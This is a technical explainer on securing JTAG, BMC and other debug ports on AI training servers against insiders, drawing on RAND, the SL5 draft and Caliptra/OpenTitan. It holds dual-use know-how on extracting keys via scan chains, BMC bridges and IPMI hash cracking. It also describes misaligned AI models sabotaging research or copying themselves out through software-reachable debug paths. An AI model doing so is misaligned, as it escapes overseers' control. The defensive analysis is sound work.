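# Hardware-enforced access control for debug and maintenance ports on AI training hardware

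## What debug ports are and why AI training hardware has them

A debug port is an interface that lets an outside tool observe or control a chip below the level of its normal software. With a cable and a small adapter, an engineer can stop a processor between two instructions, read and change the data it holds, and then restart it. The operating system may have no record of this. Almost every complex chip has at least one debug port. The accelerators that train AI models (GPUs and similar processors) have them, and so do other chips on the same server board, including the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that controls the server's power, firmware and consoles.

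Engineers need these ports to build and repair hardware, but an unprotected port would also let a dishonest technician copy secrets out of a machine or replace its firmware, the low-level code that runs beneath the operating system. The usual protection is a debug gate, hardware logic that blocks the port until a condition is met, such as the user presenting valid cryptographic proof of permission. Because the gate is a circuit, even an administrator who controls all the software on the server can't open a well-designed one without meeting that condition.

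Makers of commercial AI accelerators publish little about their debug gates. Much of the public detail comes from two open-source security blocks, Caliptra and OpenTitan.

### How JTAG works

The most common debug port is JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, which drafted it in the 1980s. Circuit boards had become too dense for factory testers to touch every solder joint with a probe, so the group proposed building test circuitry into the chips. The IEEE published JTAG as standard 1149.1 in 1990.

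JTAG needs four wires. TCK carries a clock, TDI carries data into the chip one bit per clock tick, TDO carries data out, and TMS controls the test logic. Some chips add a fifth wire, TRST, which resets that logic.

The wires lead to the test access port, or TAP, a state machine with sixteen states. At each clock tick, the value on TMS selects one of two next states. Starting from idle, the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0 on TMS leads to a state in which bits from TDI move into the instruction register, while 1, 0, 0 leads to one in which they move into a data register. Holding TMS at 1 for five ticks resets the TAP from any state, so a tool can always start over, even if the current state is unknown.

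The instruction determines which data register sits between TDI and TDO. IDCODE selects a 32-bit number that identifies the maker, part and version. BYPASS selects a single bit, so that data passes through the chip with one clock cycle of delay. This is useful because board designers often chain several chips together, connecting the TDO of one to the TDI of the next, so that a tool on one connector can address any of them. Makers may also define private instructions, which they need not document, and they usually put the powerful debug functions there. The 1990 standard includes no password or key, so anyone who can drive the wires can issue any instruction the chip accepts, unless the maker has added access control.

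JTAG was originally designed for boundary scan. The designer places a one-bit cell between each pin and the logic inside the chip, and links the cells into one long register. A tester can then set the output pins of one chip, read the input pins of its neighbour and find a broken joint without touching it.

Scan chains give deeper access to a chip. They are part of design for test (DFT), the circuits that expose a chip's internal state for factory testing. Designers replace ordinary flip-flops, the one-bit memory cells in the chip's logic, with versions that have an extra input. In test mode, these inputs link the flip-flops into long shift registers. The tester shifts in a chosen pattern, runs the chip for one clock cycle and shifts out the contents of the flip-flops. A wrong bit indicates a defect. If an encryption circuit's flip-flops held a key at that moment, the output includes the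 key. An attacker would still have to work out which bit is which, but can do so by feeding in known inputs and watching which bits change.

Processor debug is the function most software engineers know. In the open RISC-V specification, which the processors in Caliptra and OpenTitan follow, a tool uses JTAG to reach a block called the debug module. The tool sets a halt-request bit, waits for a status bit to confirm that the processor has stopped, and then issues commands that read or write the processor's registers. It can access memory by making the stopped processor execute a few instructions. Some designs also connect the debug module directly to the chip's internal bus, so the tool can read memory while the processor keeps running.

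### Why makers keep the ports

Manufacturers first test every die using scan chains, which find more defects than any practical amount of testing through the normal pins. Engineers then power on the first samples of a new design, a stage called bring-up. Firmware at this stage often fails before it can print a message, so the debug port may be the only way to find out what went wrong.

Operators still need debug access once the hardware is in the data centre, because when an accelerator hangs, the software that would report the fault has usually hung with it. The problem is worse in training than in ordinary computing, because one job runs in step across thousands of accelerators, and one bad part can stall the job or feed wrong numbers into it. If the operator cannot find the cause, it returns the part under a return merchandise authorization (RMA) to the maker, whose failure analysts want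 the same access that the factory had.

A maker could permanently disable the port before shipment. This would reduce the attack surface but also make it harder for the maker to learn from failures. An analyst who cannot look inside a returned accelerator may be unable to tell a single cracked joint from a design error present in every unit sold. Operators would also scrap parts that a technician could have repaired. That tradeoff is often acceptable for cheap chips, but most makers will want to keep some form of access to an accelerator that costs as much as a car. The engineering problem is then to decide who may open the port, on which device and in what condition.

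### Fuses, signatures and secure boot

A debug gate depends on a handful of security mechanisms that the rest of the chip uses as well.

A fuse is a one-time-programmable bit on the chip. The factory can change it once, and normally nobody can change it back. Fuses hold small secrets, as well as settings that a later software attack must not be able to change.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length. The widely used SHA-384, for example, produces 384 bits. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, so a hash can represent a large file.

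Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with a private key and keeps that key secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the message has not changed, but cannot produce a new signature.

Secure boot combines the three. After reset, the processor runs the boot ROM, code that the factory built into the silicon and nobody can alter. A typical sequence then goes as follows:

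1. The boot ROM loads the firmware, its signature and the maker's public key from flash memory.
2. It hashes the public key and compares the result with a hash in the fuses. A match shows that the key is the maker's.
3. It uses the key to check the signature on the firmware.
4. If the check passes, the processor starts the firmware, which checks the next piece of code in the same way. If it fails, the chip stops or enters a recovery mode.

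Every later check relies on the boot ROM and the fuses, which engineers call the root of trust. If either is wrong, later checks cannot reliably detect the error.

Attestation lets a remote party check which firmware a chip has loaded. The chip records the hash of each piece of firmware as it loads, called a measurement. The remote party sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns the measurements and the number, signed with a private key that only this chip holds. The remote party then compares the measurements with the hashes of approved firmware. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old response.

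An open debug port can defeat both mechanisms without breaking any cryptography. A technician could wait until step 3 has passed, then halt the processor and overwrite the firmware in memory. The chip would then run different code, even though the signature was valid and the measurement was correct. A remote party relying on the attestation report would not detect the change unless the report also included the state of the debug port.

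### What an open port exposes on a training node

The most valuable data on a training server are the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that encode what the model can do. An operator can encrypt them on disk and on the network, but the accelerator's arithmetic circuits need unencrypted numbers. During training, the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the accelerator's main memory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, calls for tamper protection of both the compute cores and the accelerator memory because data is unencrypted there during computation.

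Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, an attacker can run a stolen copy with only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to infer from their structure.

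JTAG is a slow way to steal model weights, though. At 50 million bits per second, an optimistic rate for a single data wire, one terabyte takes about 44 hours before any protocol overhead, and RAND estimates that frontier models are terabytes in size. Training software also divides a large model among many accelerators, so the thief would have to extract data from several. A 256-bit key takes only about five microseconds to cross the same wire, so keys look like the more realistic target for someone with a probe and a few minutes alone. Similarly, RAND reports that many experts think side channels such as electromagnetic leakage are too slow to carry a full set of weights, but these channels can leak the key that decrypts them.

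Firmware is the attacker's next target because it implements the other protections. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify accelerator firmware can disable memory isolation (the barrier that keeps the host computer out of the accelerator's memory), attestation and the encrypted data paths. The altered firmware can then send data out through the server's fast connections, so the attacker no longer needs the slow debug connection.

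A debug port can also expose the keys that prove an accelerator's identity. Thiergart and colleagues describe a design in which keys embedded in fuses during manufacture serve as the accelerator's "unforgeable identity", and data providers use attestation to confirm that the accelerator is genuine before they send anything sensitive. The identity is unforgeable only while the key stays inside the chip. If a debugger can read the key, or the unique device secret (UDS) from which some chips derive it, an attacker can use an ordinary computer to sign attestation reports in the accelerator's name and collect whatever the provider sends.

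Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected environment in the host's CPU, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Current products' security guarantees therefore don't cover a technician who attaches a probe to the board.

### The insiders

An insider is someone who misuses legitimate physical, administrative or signing access. Debug ports are especially useful to insiders because the ports are meant for staff. RAND's examples of less secure ways around a main security system include interfaces for technical personnel, which can receive less scrutiny than public ones. Five roles cover most of the ways a trusted person could misuse a port.

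| Role | Legitimate access | Possible misuse of a debug port |
|---|---|---|
| Technician with physical access | Opens servers, swaps parts, attaches cables | Connects a probe to a JTAG header or to bare pads on the board |
| Server administrator | Controls the host's software and often the BMC, usually from a distance | Uses debug paths that other chips on the board can drive |
| Firmware engineer | Writes code that the maker or operator later signs | Hides a command that opens the port inside validly signed firmware |
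| Holder of unlock keys | Approves debug unlocks, the authenticated opening of a port on one device | Approves an unlock for a machine that needs no repair |
| Supplier's employee | Works for the chip designer, board maker or repair contractor | Ships a part with its port open, or reads out a returned part |

Many controls work by separating physical access from signing authority. A technician can touch the chip but has no signing key, and the key holder may never enter the data centre. These controls fail if two people collude or if one person acquires two of the roles. A spy from outside can also gain an insider's access by bribing a technician or stealing an administrator's credentials. RAND observes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who impersonate them.

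### Security levels and the SL5 draft

How much protection a port needs depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level (SL) for each:

- SL1 can likely thwart amateurs.
- SL2 can likely thwart most professional attackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort.
- SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
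- SL4 adds most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

A company at SL2 does not claim it can withstand attacks by its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND later extended the security-level scheme to algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model, and identified 44 attack vectors against them.

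In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about purpose-built facilities that run finished models. It concludes that operators can build them today with proven technology if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software is a poor fit for training because researchers keep changing the code, so the 2026 conclusion can't be extended to training clusters without further argument.

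The SL5 draft is based on RAND's top security level. The SL5 Task Force, which publishes it, started in March 2025. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes the Task Force as a project inside a US non-profit organisation that works with AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip providers. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, a preliminary and non-binding draft, appeared in March 2026. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with the caveat that a listing does not necessarily mean endorsement.

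Thiergart and colleagues describe the main adversary as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and state infrastructure behind them. Such an opponent could easily afford to buy laboratory equipment or recruit a technician. They also name misaligned or compromised AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a distinct insider threat. Version 0.1 has no measures specific to these models, on the grounds that defences against states substantially overlap with those against models. At a debug port, a misaligned model would probably resemble the server administrator, since it could try any debug path that software can reach but would need a person's help to attach a cable.

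No control in version 0.1 names debug, JTAG or test ports. The accelerator controls focus on a root of trust, manufacturer-signed firmware, memory isolation and tamper protection. Tamper protection must extend to every place where confidential data exists in plaintext, which a strict assessor could take to include a port that reads HBM. The memory isolation rule concerns access from the host, which a JTAG connection bypasses. Buyers must test a sample of accelerators before acceptance, but an accelerator with an unprotected debug port could pass all three required tests, which check that isolation works, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

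The draft's personnel rules help more against the technician. Two authorised people must be present at all times in the zones that hold protected systems, and vendors need a continuous escort and a log of what they do. An escort can see a visitor plug in a cable, but it is much harder to tell what the visitor is reading through it.

RAND's appendix on attack methods describes an attacker who deliberately disrupts a critical service, expecting staff to bypass their own defences in the rush to fix it, for example by connecting debugging devices to a system that was supposed to stay isolated. The SL5 benchmark therefore requires security to take priority over availability, even if that means barring external devices that could help debug a critical production fault. RAND is discussing isolated networks, but whoever decides whether to unlock a chip while an expensive training run stands idle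 faces the same pressure.

The omission in the SL5 draft is partly due to its form. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a partial overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls from NIST, the US standards institute. It covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves many others to existing government baselines. The draft does not adapt the catalogue's control for ports, SC-41, or any control from its maintenance family. As reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-41 Port and I/O Device Access*, SC-41 requires an organisation to disable or remove connection ports, physically or logically, and leaves blanks for the organisation to specify which ports and which systems. Its examples are USB, Thunderbolt and FireWire. An organisation could add JTAG, but it would have to think of doing so itself.

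Requiring a debug gate in writing will not help if the chip was built without one. Thiergart and colleagues tell buyers to settle accelerator security features with the vendor before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, because nobody can add them to silicon afterwards. A debug gate is this kind of feature, so it is a strong candidate for the next version of the draft and, until then, for the purchase contract.

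## Listing the ports on a training server and choosing a state for each

A buyer can only ask for a debug gate on ports they know about, and a training server has many. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* documents the management interface of the DGX B300, an eight-GPU server, and includes a sample firmware inventory with 66 entries. The parts an administrator can update include the BMC, the BIOS that starts the host processor, two external root-of-trust chips, two programmable logic devices, two PCIe switches, twelve power supplies and the tray that holds the GPUs. The inventory lists firmware rather than debug ports, but engineers needed some way to debug each of these parts during development, and that access may still exist on the finished board.

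### Taking the inventory

The buyer starts by asking the server maker for schematics, a parts list and a diagram of each JTAG chain, and asking each chip maker which debug interfaces its chip has. Some of these documents are not public. For example, NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists the out-of-band management specification for the Hopper eight-GPU board only by its number on NVOnline, the company's partner portal. If a vendor won't answer a question about a port, the buyer should list the port as unknown in the inventory. The safest approach is to treat it as open until a test shows otherwise.

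Next, someone queries the BMC for its list of components, usually through Redfish, the standard web interface for server management. The server must be running because, according to Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail*, the BMC on Dell's servers leaves the GPU baseboard out of its inventory when the server is off.

A firmware list doesn't show connectors, so someone also has to take a server apart and look at the boards. Raptor Engineering's *OpenBMC on the ASUS KGPE-D16* describes an older server whose production board still had several unpopulated debug ports, including working JTAG and serial ports for the BMC and attachment points for AMD's processor debugger. An unpopulated port is a set of bare metal contacts to which a technician can solder a connector.

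The JTAG chains can then be checked against the schematic, preferably on a spare server. After a reset, each TAP selects IDCODE, or BYPASS if it has no IDCODE. A tool that then clocks data out of the chain receives an entry for every chip on it. An IDCODE always starts with a 1 and the BYPASS bit reads as 0, so the tool can tell where each entry begins. If a chip is missing, its TAP may be closed, or the chip may be on another chain or behind a switch that the tool has not set. The accelerator's HBM stacks have separate test ports under the IEEE 1500 standard, which connect to the accelerator rather than to the board, so the vendor has to be asked about them separately.

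Some debug functions need no cable. A PCIe device gives the host processor windows into its registers, and a window may lead to debug logic. No accelerator maker publishes a full list of such registers, but the BMC provides a well-documented case. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, HD Moore (2026) describes four bridges inside ASPEED's widely used BMC chips that, when on, let an administrator of the host read and write any address in the BMC's memory without a BMC account. One bridge runs through the chip's PCIe graphics window and another through a debug serial port. The chips ship with the bridges on, and the BMC's firmware has to switch them off. Researchers published the problem in January 2019, but manufacturers kept shipping affected parts for years.

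Serial consoles are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary login prompts. The host has one, and the BMC, switches and network cards may have them too. A console may show a boot menu before any login, and the BMC usually forwards the host's console over the network. In 19 of the 22 product entries that Moore examined, the firmware registers this forwarding at the lowest privilege level an account can have, although he cautions that a device may enforce something stricter.

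Programmable logic devices deserve close attention even though they are inexpensive. Small ones, called CPLDs, usually control a board's power-up sequence and which chips leave reset, and some also route the JTAG lines. Larger ones, called FPGAs, can have debug connections that don't look like debug ports. For example, Altera publishes an example design that carries an FPGA's debug data over Ethernet.

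Data processing units (DPUs) are network cards with their own processors, which makes them almost servers themselves. NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide* describes a DPU whose management controller runs OpenBMC, the open-source BMC firmware. The inventory should list the DPU's processor port, console and controller separately. It should also list the DPU's access to host memory, because an insider could use that access to tamper with data even when every debug port is closed. Switches may have controllers too, and NVIDIA's manual for its switch BMC includes commands for generating and installing "debug tokens". The GPU baseboard has another controller, the HMC, which NVIDIA's diagnostic tool uses to collect debug logs from the baseboard's root-of-trust chips.

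For each port, the inventory records four facts: who can reach it, what it exposes, what opens it and its state after reset.

"Who can reach it" has to include indirect routes. If the host can control the BMC and the BMC can drive the processor's debug port, the host's administrator can reach that port. The DGX B300 has an internal network link between host and BMC, so a host administrator with a BMC password can reach the BMC without access to the management network. A route can also start in the software that deploys servers. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, which sets up physical servers on request, that let a malicious user with permission to deploy a server send raw commands to its BMC.

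"State after reset" needs a separate measurement for each kind of reset and one with the host off. The BMC runs on standby power, so it is listening before the host executes its first instruction and keeps running after the host shuts down.

The table below shows a finished inventory for a typical eight-accelerator server. Rows marked "illustrative" describe a plausible design because the vendors have not published the facts. A buyer should replace these rows with the vendor's answers and the results of tests.

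| Port | Who can reach it | What it exposes | What opens it | State after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator TAPs (illustrative) | Technician with a probe; the HMC, if the board connects it | Compute cores, HBM, possibly keys | Authorisation signed by the maker | Closed |
| Accelerator debug registers over PCIe (illustrative) | Host administrator | Internal state, possibly HBM | A setting in the accelerator's firmware | Closed until the firmware changes it |
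| Host processor debug port (illustrative) | Technician; anyone who controls the BMC, if the board connects the two | Host memory and processor registers | Maker's authorisation; for remote use, also a jumper and a password | Closed |
| Host serial console | Technician; BMC users over the network | Boot messages, boot menu, login prompt | A password, though the boot menu may need none | Open |
| BMC JTAG and serial ports (illustrative) | Technician | BMC memory, stored passwords, flash | Nothing, unless fuses close the port | Open |
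| Bridges from the host into an ASPEED BMC | Host administrator | All BMC memory and flash | Nothing | Open until BMC firmware closes them |
| Programmable logic (illustrative) | Technician; the BMC, through updates | Power sequence, reset lines, JTAG routing | Nothing, unless the maker sets a lock bit | Open |
| Network cards and DPUs (illustrative) | Technician; host administrator; the card's own controller | Network traffic, keys, the card's memory | Maker's authorisation for JTAG; a password for the console | JTAG closed, console open |
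| Switches (illustrative) | Technician; the BMC | Traffic between chips, routing settings | Debug token from the maker | Closed |
| BMC management interface | Anyone on the management network; host administrator | Power, firmware, consoles, any debug lines the BMC drives | A password, or a flaw in the login | Open whenever the server has mains power |

### Four possible states

A port on a production server can be permanently disabled by a fuse, locked until someone authenticates, limited to boundary scan, or left open. NXP's i.MX processors support all four states. They are used in embedded devices rather than training servers, but their documentation is public.

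Freescale Semiconductor (2015), the original maker of the i.MX line, listed three modes for the i.MX 6: no debug, secure JTAG and JTAG enabled. Digi, which builds boards around these chips, describes a finer choice for the later i.MX8M Mini:

- *JTAG disabled* blocks everything, including boundary scan.
- *Debugging disabled* blocks the debug functions but keeps boundary scan.
- *Secure* opens the port only to a tool that passes a challenge-response check with a 56-bit secret key, which is short by current standards.
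- *Enabled* has no protection and is the default.

Permanent closure is the simplest state to defend because there is no unlock key to steal and no approver to bribe, and a tester only has to show that the port never responds. However, it makes failure analysis harder, and a mistake when closing the port can damage a good chip beyond repair.

An authenticated unlock keeps repairs possible, and NVIDIA has some form of it for its data centre products. NVIDIA's *Operational Security Requirements* requires an operator who has used a debug token on a compute tray to remove the token and then factory-reset the storage of the BMC, the HMC and the CPU. These instructions cover a tray with NVIDIA's Grace processors, not an eight-GPU server, and they don't explain what a token opens. The reset requirement suggests that NVIDIA doesn't trust the tray's stored settings after a debug session. The main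 argument against an authenticated unlock is that it gives attackers a new target, since anyone who obtains a valid authorisation can open the port.

Leaving only boundary scan enabled is a compromise that lets factories and repair shops test solder joints while processor debug stays blocked. Digi recommends against disabling JTAG completely on another chip, the i.MX6UL, because its factory uses boundary scan and losing it could affect returns. On a training server, however, a tool that controls a chip's pins through boundary scan can often read or rewrite the flash memory connected to them, and it may be able to drive reset lines. This state is a reasonable choice if the flash contains only signed firmware and encrypted secrets.

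An open port suits bring-up, but it may also be the default on purchased hardware. NXP's *Secure JTAG for i.MXRT10xx* confirms that the JTAG controller on that family is unsecured until someone programs a fuse. Open ports belong on laboratory machines that never hold real weights or production keys.

Choosing a JTAG mode may not make it permanent. On the i.MX8M Mini, software can override the fuse settings through shadow registers, which hold a working copy of the fuse values, until the manufacturer also locks the JTAG mode. An inventory should therefore record the lock as well as the mode, and how much of the chip each setting covers. Microchip's *Physical Restrictions for JTAG Debug Mode* describes a processor on which a one-time setting called SECDBG permanently blocks debugging of the secure software but leaves the rest of the software open to a debugger. A supplier could truthfully say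 that this chip has debug disabled by fuse, and a buyer could easily take that to mean that all debugging is blocked.

For the server in the table, an authenticated unlock best suits the accelerators and host processors, because they are expensive and their makers need to study failures. Permanent closure suits the BMC and DPU ports, since an operator can replace those boards for a small fraction of the GPU tray's price. It also suits the programmable logic, as long as the maker can still deliver signed updates by another route. The host console is harder to close because operators use it every day, but they can put a password on the boot menu and limit who can connect. The BMC's network interface has to stay open to someone, and it deserves the most attention because it can give access to many of the other ports.

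### How a BMC makes a local port remote

A technician has to stand next to a server to use its JTAG connector. If the board designer has connected the BMC to the debug lines, the BMC can provide JTAG access without anyone there. ASSET InterTech's *Microsoft Project Olympus Schematics and Embedded JTAG Run-Control* describes a Microsoft server design in which the BMC is supposed to drive JTAG itself, without an attached cable. ASSET InterTech, which sells debugging tools, promotes this approach in *At-Scale Test* as a way to debug hundreds or thousands of servers simultaneously.

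Intel's version is called At-Scale Debug. According to the unofficial *Intel ASD/ACD Guide*, it works as follows:

1. An engineer starts a debugger on a workstation and connects over the network to a service on the BMC.
2. The service translates each request into signals on the BMC's pins, which connect to the processor's TAP.
3. The processor halts, and the BMC sends the contents of its registers or memory back over the network.

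The guide rates this access as equivalent to physical JTAG. It also lists a build option for sending debug messages over I3C, a newer two-wire bus between chips, so an inventory that covers only the four JTAG wires could miss a debug path. Either connection lets a server administrator do much of what an on-site technician can, but remotely and on many machines at once.

The BMC can also weaken a port by replacing the firmware that controls it. On the DGX B300, an administrator can send new firmware through the BMC to the GPU tray, the programmable logic and the external roots of trust. The BMC normally installs only newer versions, but a "ForceUpdate" setting overrides this. Unless the receiving chip refuses old versions, an insider could install an earlier, validly signed release with a known flaw in its debug controls.

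NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* shows that someone who controls a BMC can also weaken the host's security. NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC firmware package from AMI and wrote nine working exploits. In tests, the team used the BMC to write to the flash chip that holds the host's boot settings and turn off secure boot on the host.

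Ordinary management commands can also amount to debug access, and a list of JTAG connectors would not include them. Moore catalogued 1,498 command entries across 19 vendors and placed 252 of them in his deepest category, which covers direct access to the host's chips, memory or boot flash.

### Cutting the remote path

The most dependable way to block remote debugging is to break the connection it uses on the board. ASSET InterTech's *At-Scale Debug Hardware Design Guidelines* confirms that remote debugging requires a connection between the BMC and the processor's JTAG chain. A buyer with a large enough order can ask for boards without the parts that complete this connection. The operator then has to send a technician for every debug session, which is slow but means the physical access rules apply again.

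A jumper, a small removable link on the board, is a compromise for operators who occasionally need remote debugging. Intel's *Security Manager*, an archived software project for OpenBMC, combined a jumper with a dedicated debug account. Intel wrote it because OpenBMC at the time always started the debug service without checking the jumper or the account's password. Under Intel's requirements, the debug account's password could be set only from the host, ordinary BMC credentials did not work for debugging, and the BMC logged every session and every change to the jumper. To start a debug session alone, a person would therefore have needed access to the board, the host and the management network.

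Such a design has two possible weaknesses to check for. Intel's project describes the jumper as a signal that the BMC monitors. If that is all it does, compromised BMC firmware could ignore it, whereas a jumper that physically breaks the JTAG line would still block access. The second weakness is that the account rule depends on the firmware build. The unofficial guide tells users to log in with BMC credentials, which Intel's requirements were meant to prevent.

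A closed gate inside the processor or accelerator protects the port even if the BMC is fully compromised, because the BMC can drive the wires but won't get a useful response. The gate therefore matters more than any BMC setting, but operators should still remove the debug service from production firmware, where it has no use. The guide's production settings turn At-Scale Debug off but leave automatic crash dumps on. Those dumps contain processor registers, which may hold keys or other secrets, so operators should control access to them as carefully as access to a debug port.

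Firmware updates need a separate control, because cutting the JTAG wires does not stop them. Each chip should check the signature on its own firmware and refuse versions older than the manufacturer's minimum, because whoever controls the BMC can skip checks that only the BMC makes.

The remaining work is on the network. Moore's DEF CON version of *Lights Out* advises operators to disable IPMI, the older management protocol, and use Redfish instead. It also recommends giving each BMC a dedicated network port, putting each device on a separate virtual network where possible, using unique usernames and passwords, and turning off the KCS channel, which lets the host control its BMC without a password. If the BMC can't filter traffic, the network has to. An older revision of OpenBMC's *Network security considerations* notes that OpenBMC has no firewall.

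### How exposed BMCs are in practice

Two sets of measurements from 2026 suggest that many operators have not isolated their BMCs. Neither set included tests for open JTAG ports.

The Hacker News reports that on 6 May 2026 the Israeli security company Lava searched for BMCs that anyone on the internet could reach through IPMI. The search found 36,872 hosts, more than 14,000 of them in the United States. During login, but before the requester was authenticated, 24,650 of the 36,872 hosts sent a code calculated from an account's password and some values the requester already knew. This weakness is in the IPMI 2.0 standard and has been public since 2013. An attacker can record the code and test password guesses against it on other hardware, where no lockout applies and no failed logins reach the BMC.

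The number of BMCs an attacker could enter is smaller and less certain. For 2,340 hosts, the data returned for a named account matched a password from a public wordlist. For another 6,240, the data returned for an empty username matched a weak password. BTW Media notes that Lava counted internet addresses at one moment, and that each address may not correspond to exactly one server. It also notes that a matched password does not prove anyone logged in.

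A unique factory password doesn't solve the problem. Supermicro's is ten capital letters, so there are about 141 trillion possibilities. Eight GPUs can try them all in roughly an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*. Lava recovered the factory passwords for two current Supermicro servers at a US company that rents out GPU machines. It did not log in, and the company closed the exposure after Lava reported it.

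In a broader study, Moore's team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, used AI models to help analyse the code, and confirmed some of the results on nine physical servers. He reported 123 vulnerabilities, 23 of them critical or high in severity. His slides list the findings across 31 vendors. News coverage linked them to eight, but that figure refers to the 35 security advisories he had drafted. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but four attack chains affecting three vendors' firmware are more serious because they need no credentials.

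To estimate how many devices were at risk, Moore scanned the public internet and analysed an anonymised sample of 130,448 devices on internal networks. Network World reports that these networks belonged to customers of runZero, the company he co-founded. In the DEF CON figures, which include devices with default or weak passwords, the share of internal devices that an attacker could enter without cracking a password hash rose from 12% before his findings to 30% with them. On the public internet, it rose from 8% to 21%. The Black Hat slides count only devices that need no credential, and their share rose from 8% to 29% internally and from 2% to 23% publicly.

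The gap between internal and public networks may be smaller than it looks. About 22% of the hosts in Moore's public scan were decoys that researchers and defenders set up to attract attackers. Moore counted these decoys in the total but did not test them. Excluding them would raise the public share in the Black Hat figures to about 29%, the same as the internal share.

Neither study sampled AI training clusters specifically, and a company that guards its weights carefully may isolate its BMCs better than the average runZero customer. But AI clusters use some of the same products. Network World reports that some affected controllers manage a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware, and that NVIDIA's BlueField is built on OpenBMC, one of the affected codebases.

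These numbers cannot be used to count open debug ports, because an intruder on a BMC can halt the host processor through JTAG only if the board connects the two and the processor's gate allows the request. Given the studies' findings, though, an operator that has not tested its own network should list "anyone on the management network", whether or not they have a password, under "who can reach the BMC". The same people belong in the row of every port the BMC can drive.

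## Keeping ports closed by default with fuses and lifecycle states

The inventory above lists several ports as "closed" after reset. If software closed them, an insider who replaced that software could leave them open. Caliptra and OpenTitan therefore use a lifecycle controller, a small circuit that reads the chip's lifecycle state from fuses at power-up and sets the wires that enable or block each debug function.

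Caliptra is a root of trust that chip makers build into a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025) lists CPUs, GPUs, DPUs and TPUs (Google's AI accelerators) as intended hosts. The Caliptra Subsystem adds a fuse controller, a lifecycle controller and a second processor for the chip maker's own firmware. Its lifecycle controller comes from OpenTitan, a design for a security chip. The description below follows version 2.1, finalized in October 2025. A commercial accelerator may use different lifecycle states and names.

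### From fuses to wires

OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* gives the order of events at power-up:

1. The lifecycle controller starts in a state called RAW, with every debug function off, and waits.
2. The fuse controller reads the lifecycle fuses into registers and checks the copy.
3. The lifecycle controller decodes the state, checks it for consistency and sets its output wires.
4. The hardware samples the pins that select a TAP and starts checking the boot ROM.
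5. The processor fetches its first instruction.

The hardware therefore sets debug access before any code runs. In Caliptra, a hardware sequencer starts the fuse controller, then the lifecycle controller, and only then releases the processors from reset. When the test signal is off, OpenTitan's TAP can't put the chip into scan mode, start a self-test that would scramble live logic, or change the contents of fuses and flash.

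OpenTitan's *Life Cycle Controller Technical Specification* gives several reasons to manage the state in dedicated hardware instead of having the boot ROM read it from fuses and act on it. The boot ROM should stay simple, the chip sometimes has to change state when no software can run, and software is poorly suited to responding quickly to an attack in progress. The extra hardware is also small.

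Closing a port doesn't depend on software, but opening one on a production chip requires code in Caliptra's ROM or firmware to check the request. A flaw in that code could therefore let an unauthorized request through.

### The states and their signals

Three signals control test and debug access in Caliptra. DFT_EN enables scan chains and other test circuits across the whole chip. SOC_DFT_EN enables a more limited set of test functions in the accelerator around Caliptra. SOC_HW_DEBUG_EN opens the chip-level TAP, which lets a tool reach the debug functions that the accelerator's designers have connected to it. The table lists the signals' values in each state, as given in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025).

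| State | Use | DFT_EN | SOC_DFT_EN | SOC_HW_DEBUG_EN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | Blank chip | Low | Low | Low |
| TEST_LOCKED | Transport between test sites | Low | Low | Low |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Factory testing | High | High | High |
| MANUF | Loading secrets and identity | Low | Low* | High |
| PROD | Normal use, with RMA possible | Low | Low* | Low* |
| PROD_END | Normal use, with RMA ruled out | Low | Low* | Low* |
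| RMA | Failure analysis | High | High | High |
| SCRAP | End of life | Low | Low | Low |
| INVALID | Unrecognised fuse pattern | Low | Low | Low |

\* An authenticated debug unlock can set this signal high.

Every chip starts in RAW, where it can only move to the first TEST_UNLOCKED state. The eight numbered TEST_UNLOCKED states have TEST_LOCKED states between them, so the maker can lock a half-tested chip before shipping it to another site. According to *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, the factory tests the wafer and writes the tokens for later transitions while the chip is in a TEST_UNLOCKED state. The factory then moves the chip to MANUF, where it programs most of the other fuses and issues the chip's identity certificate.

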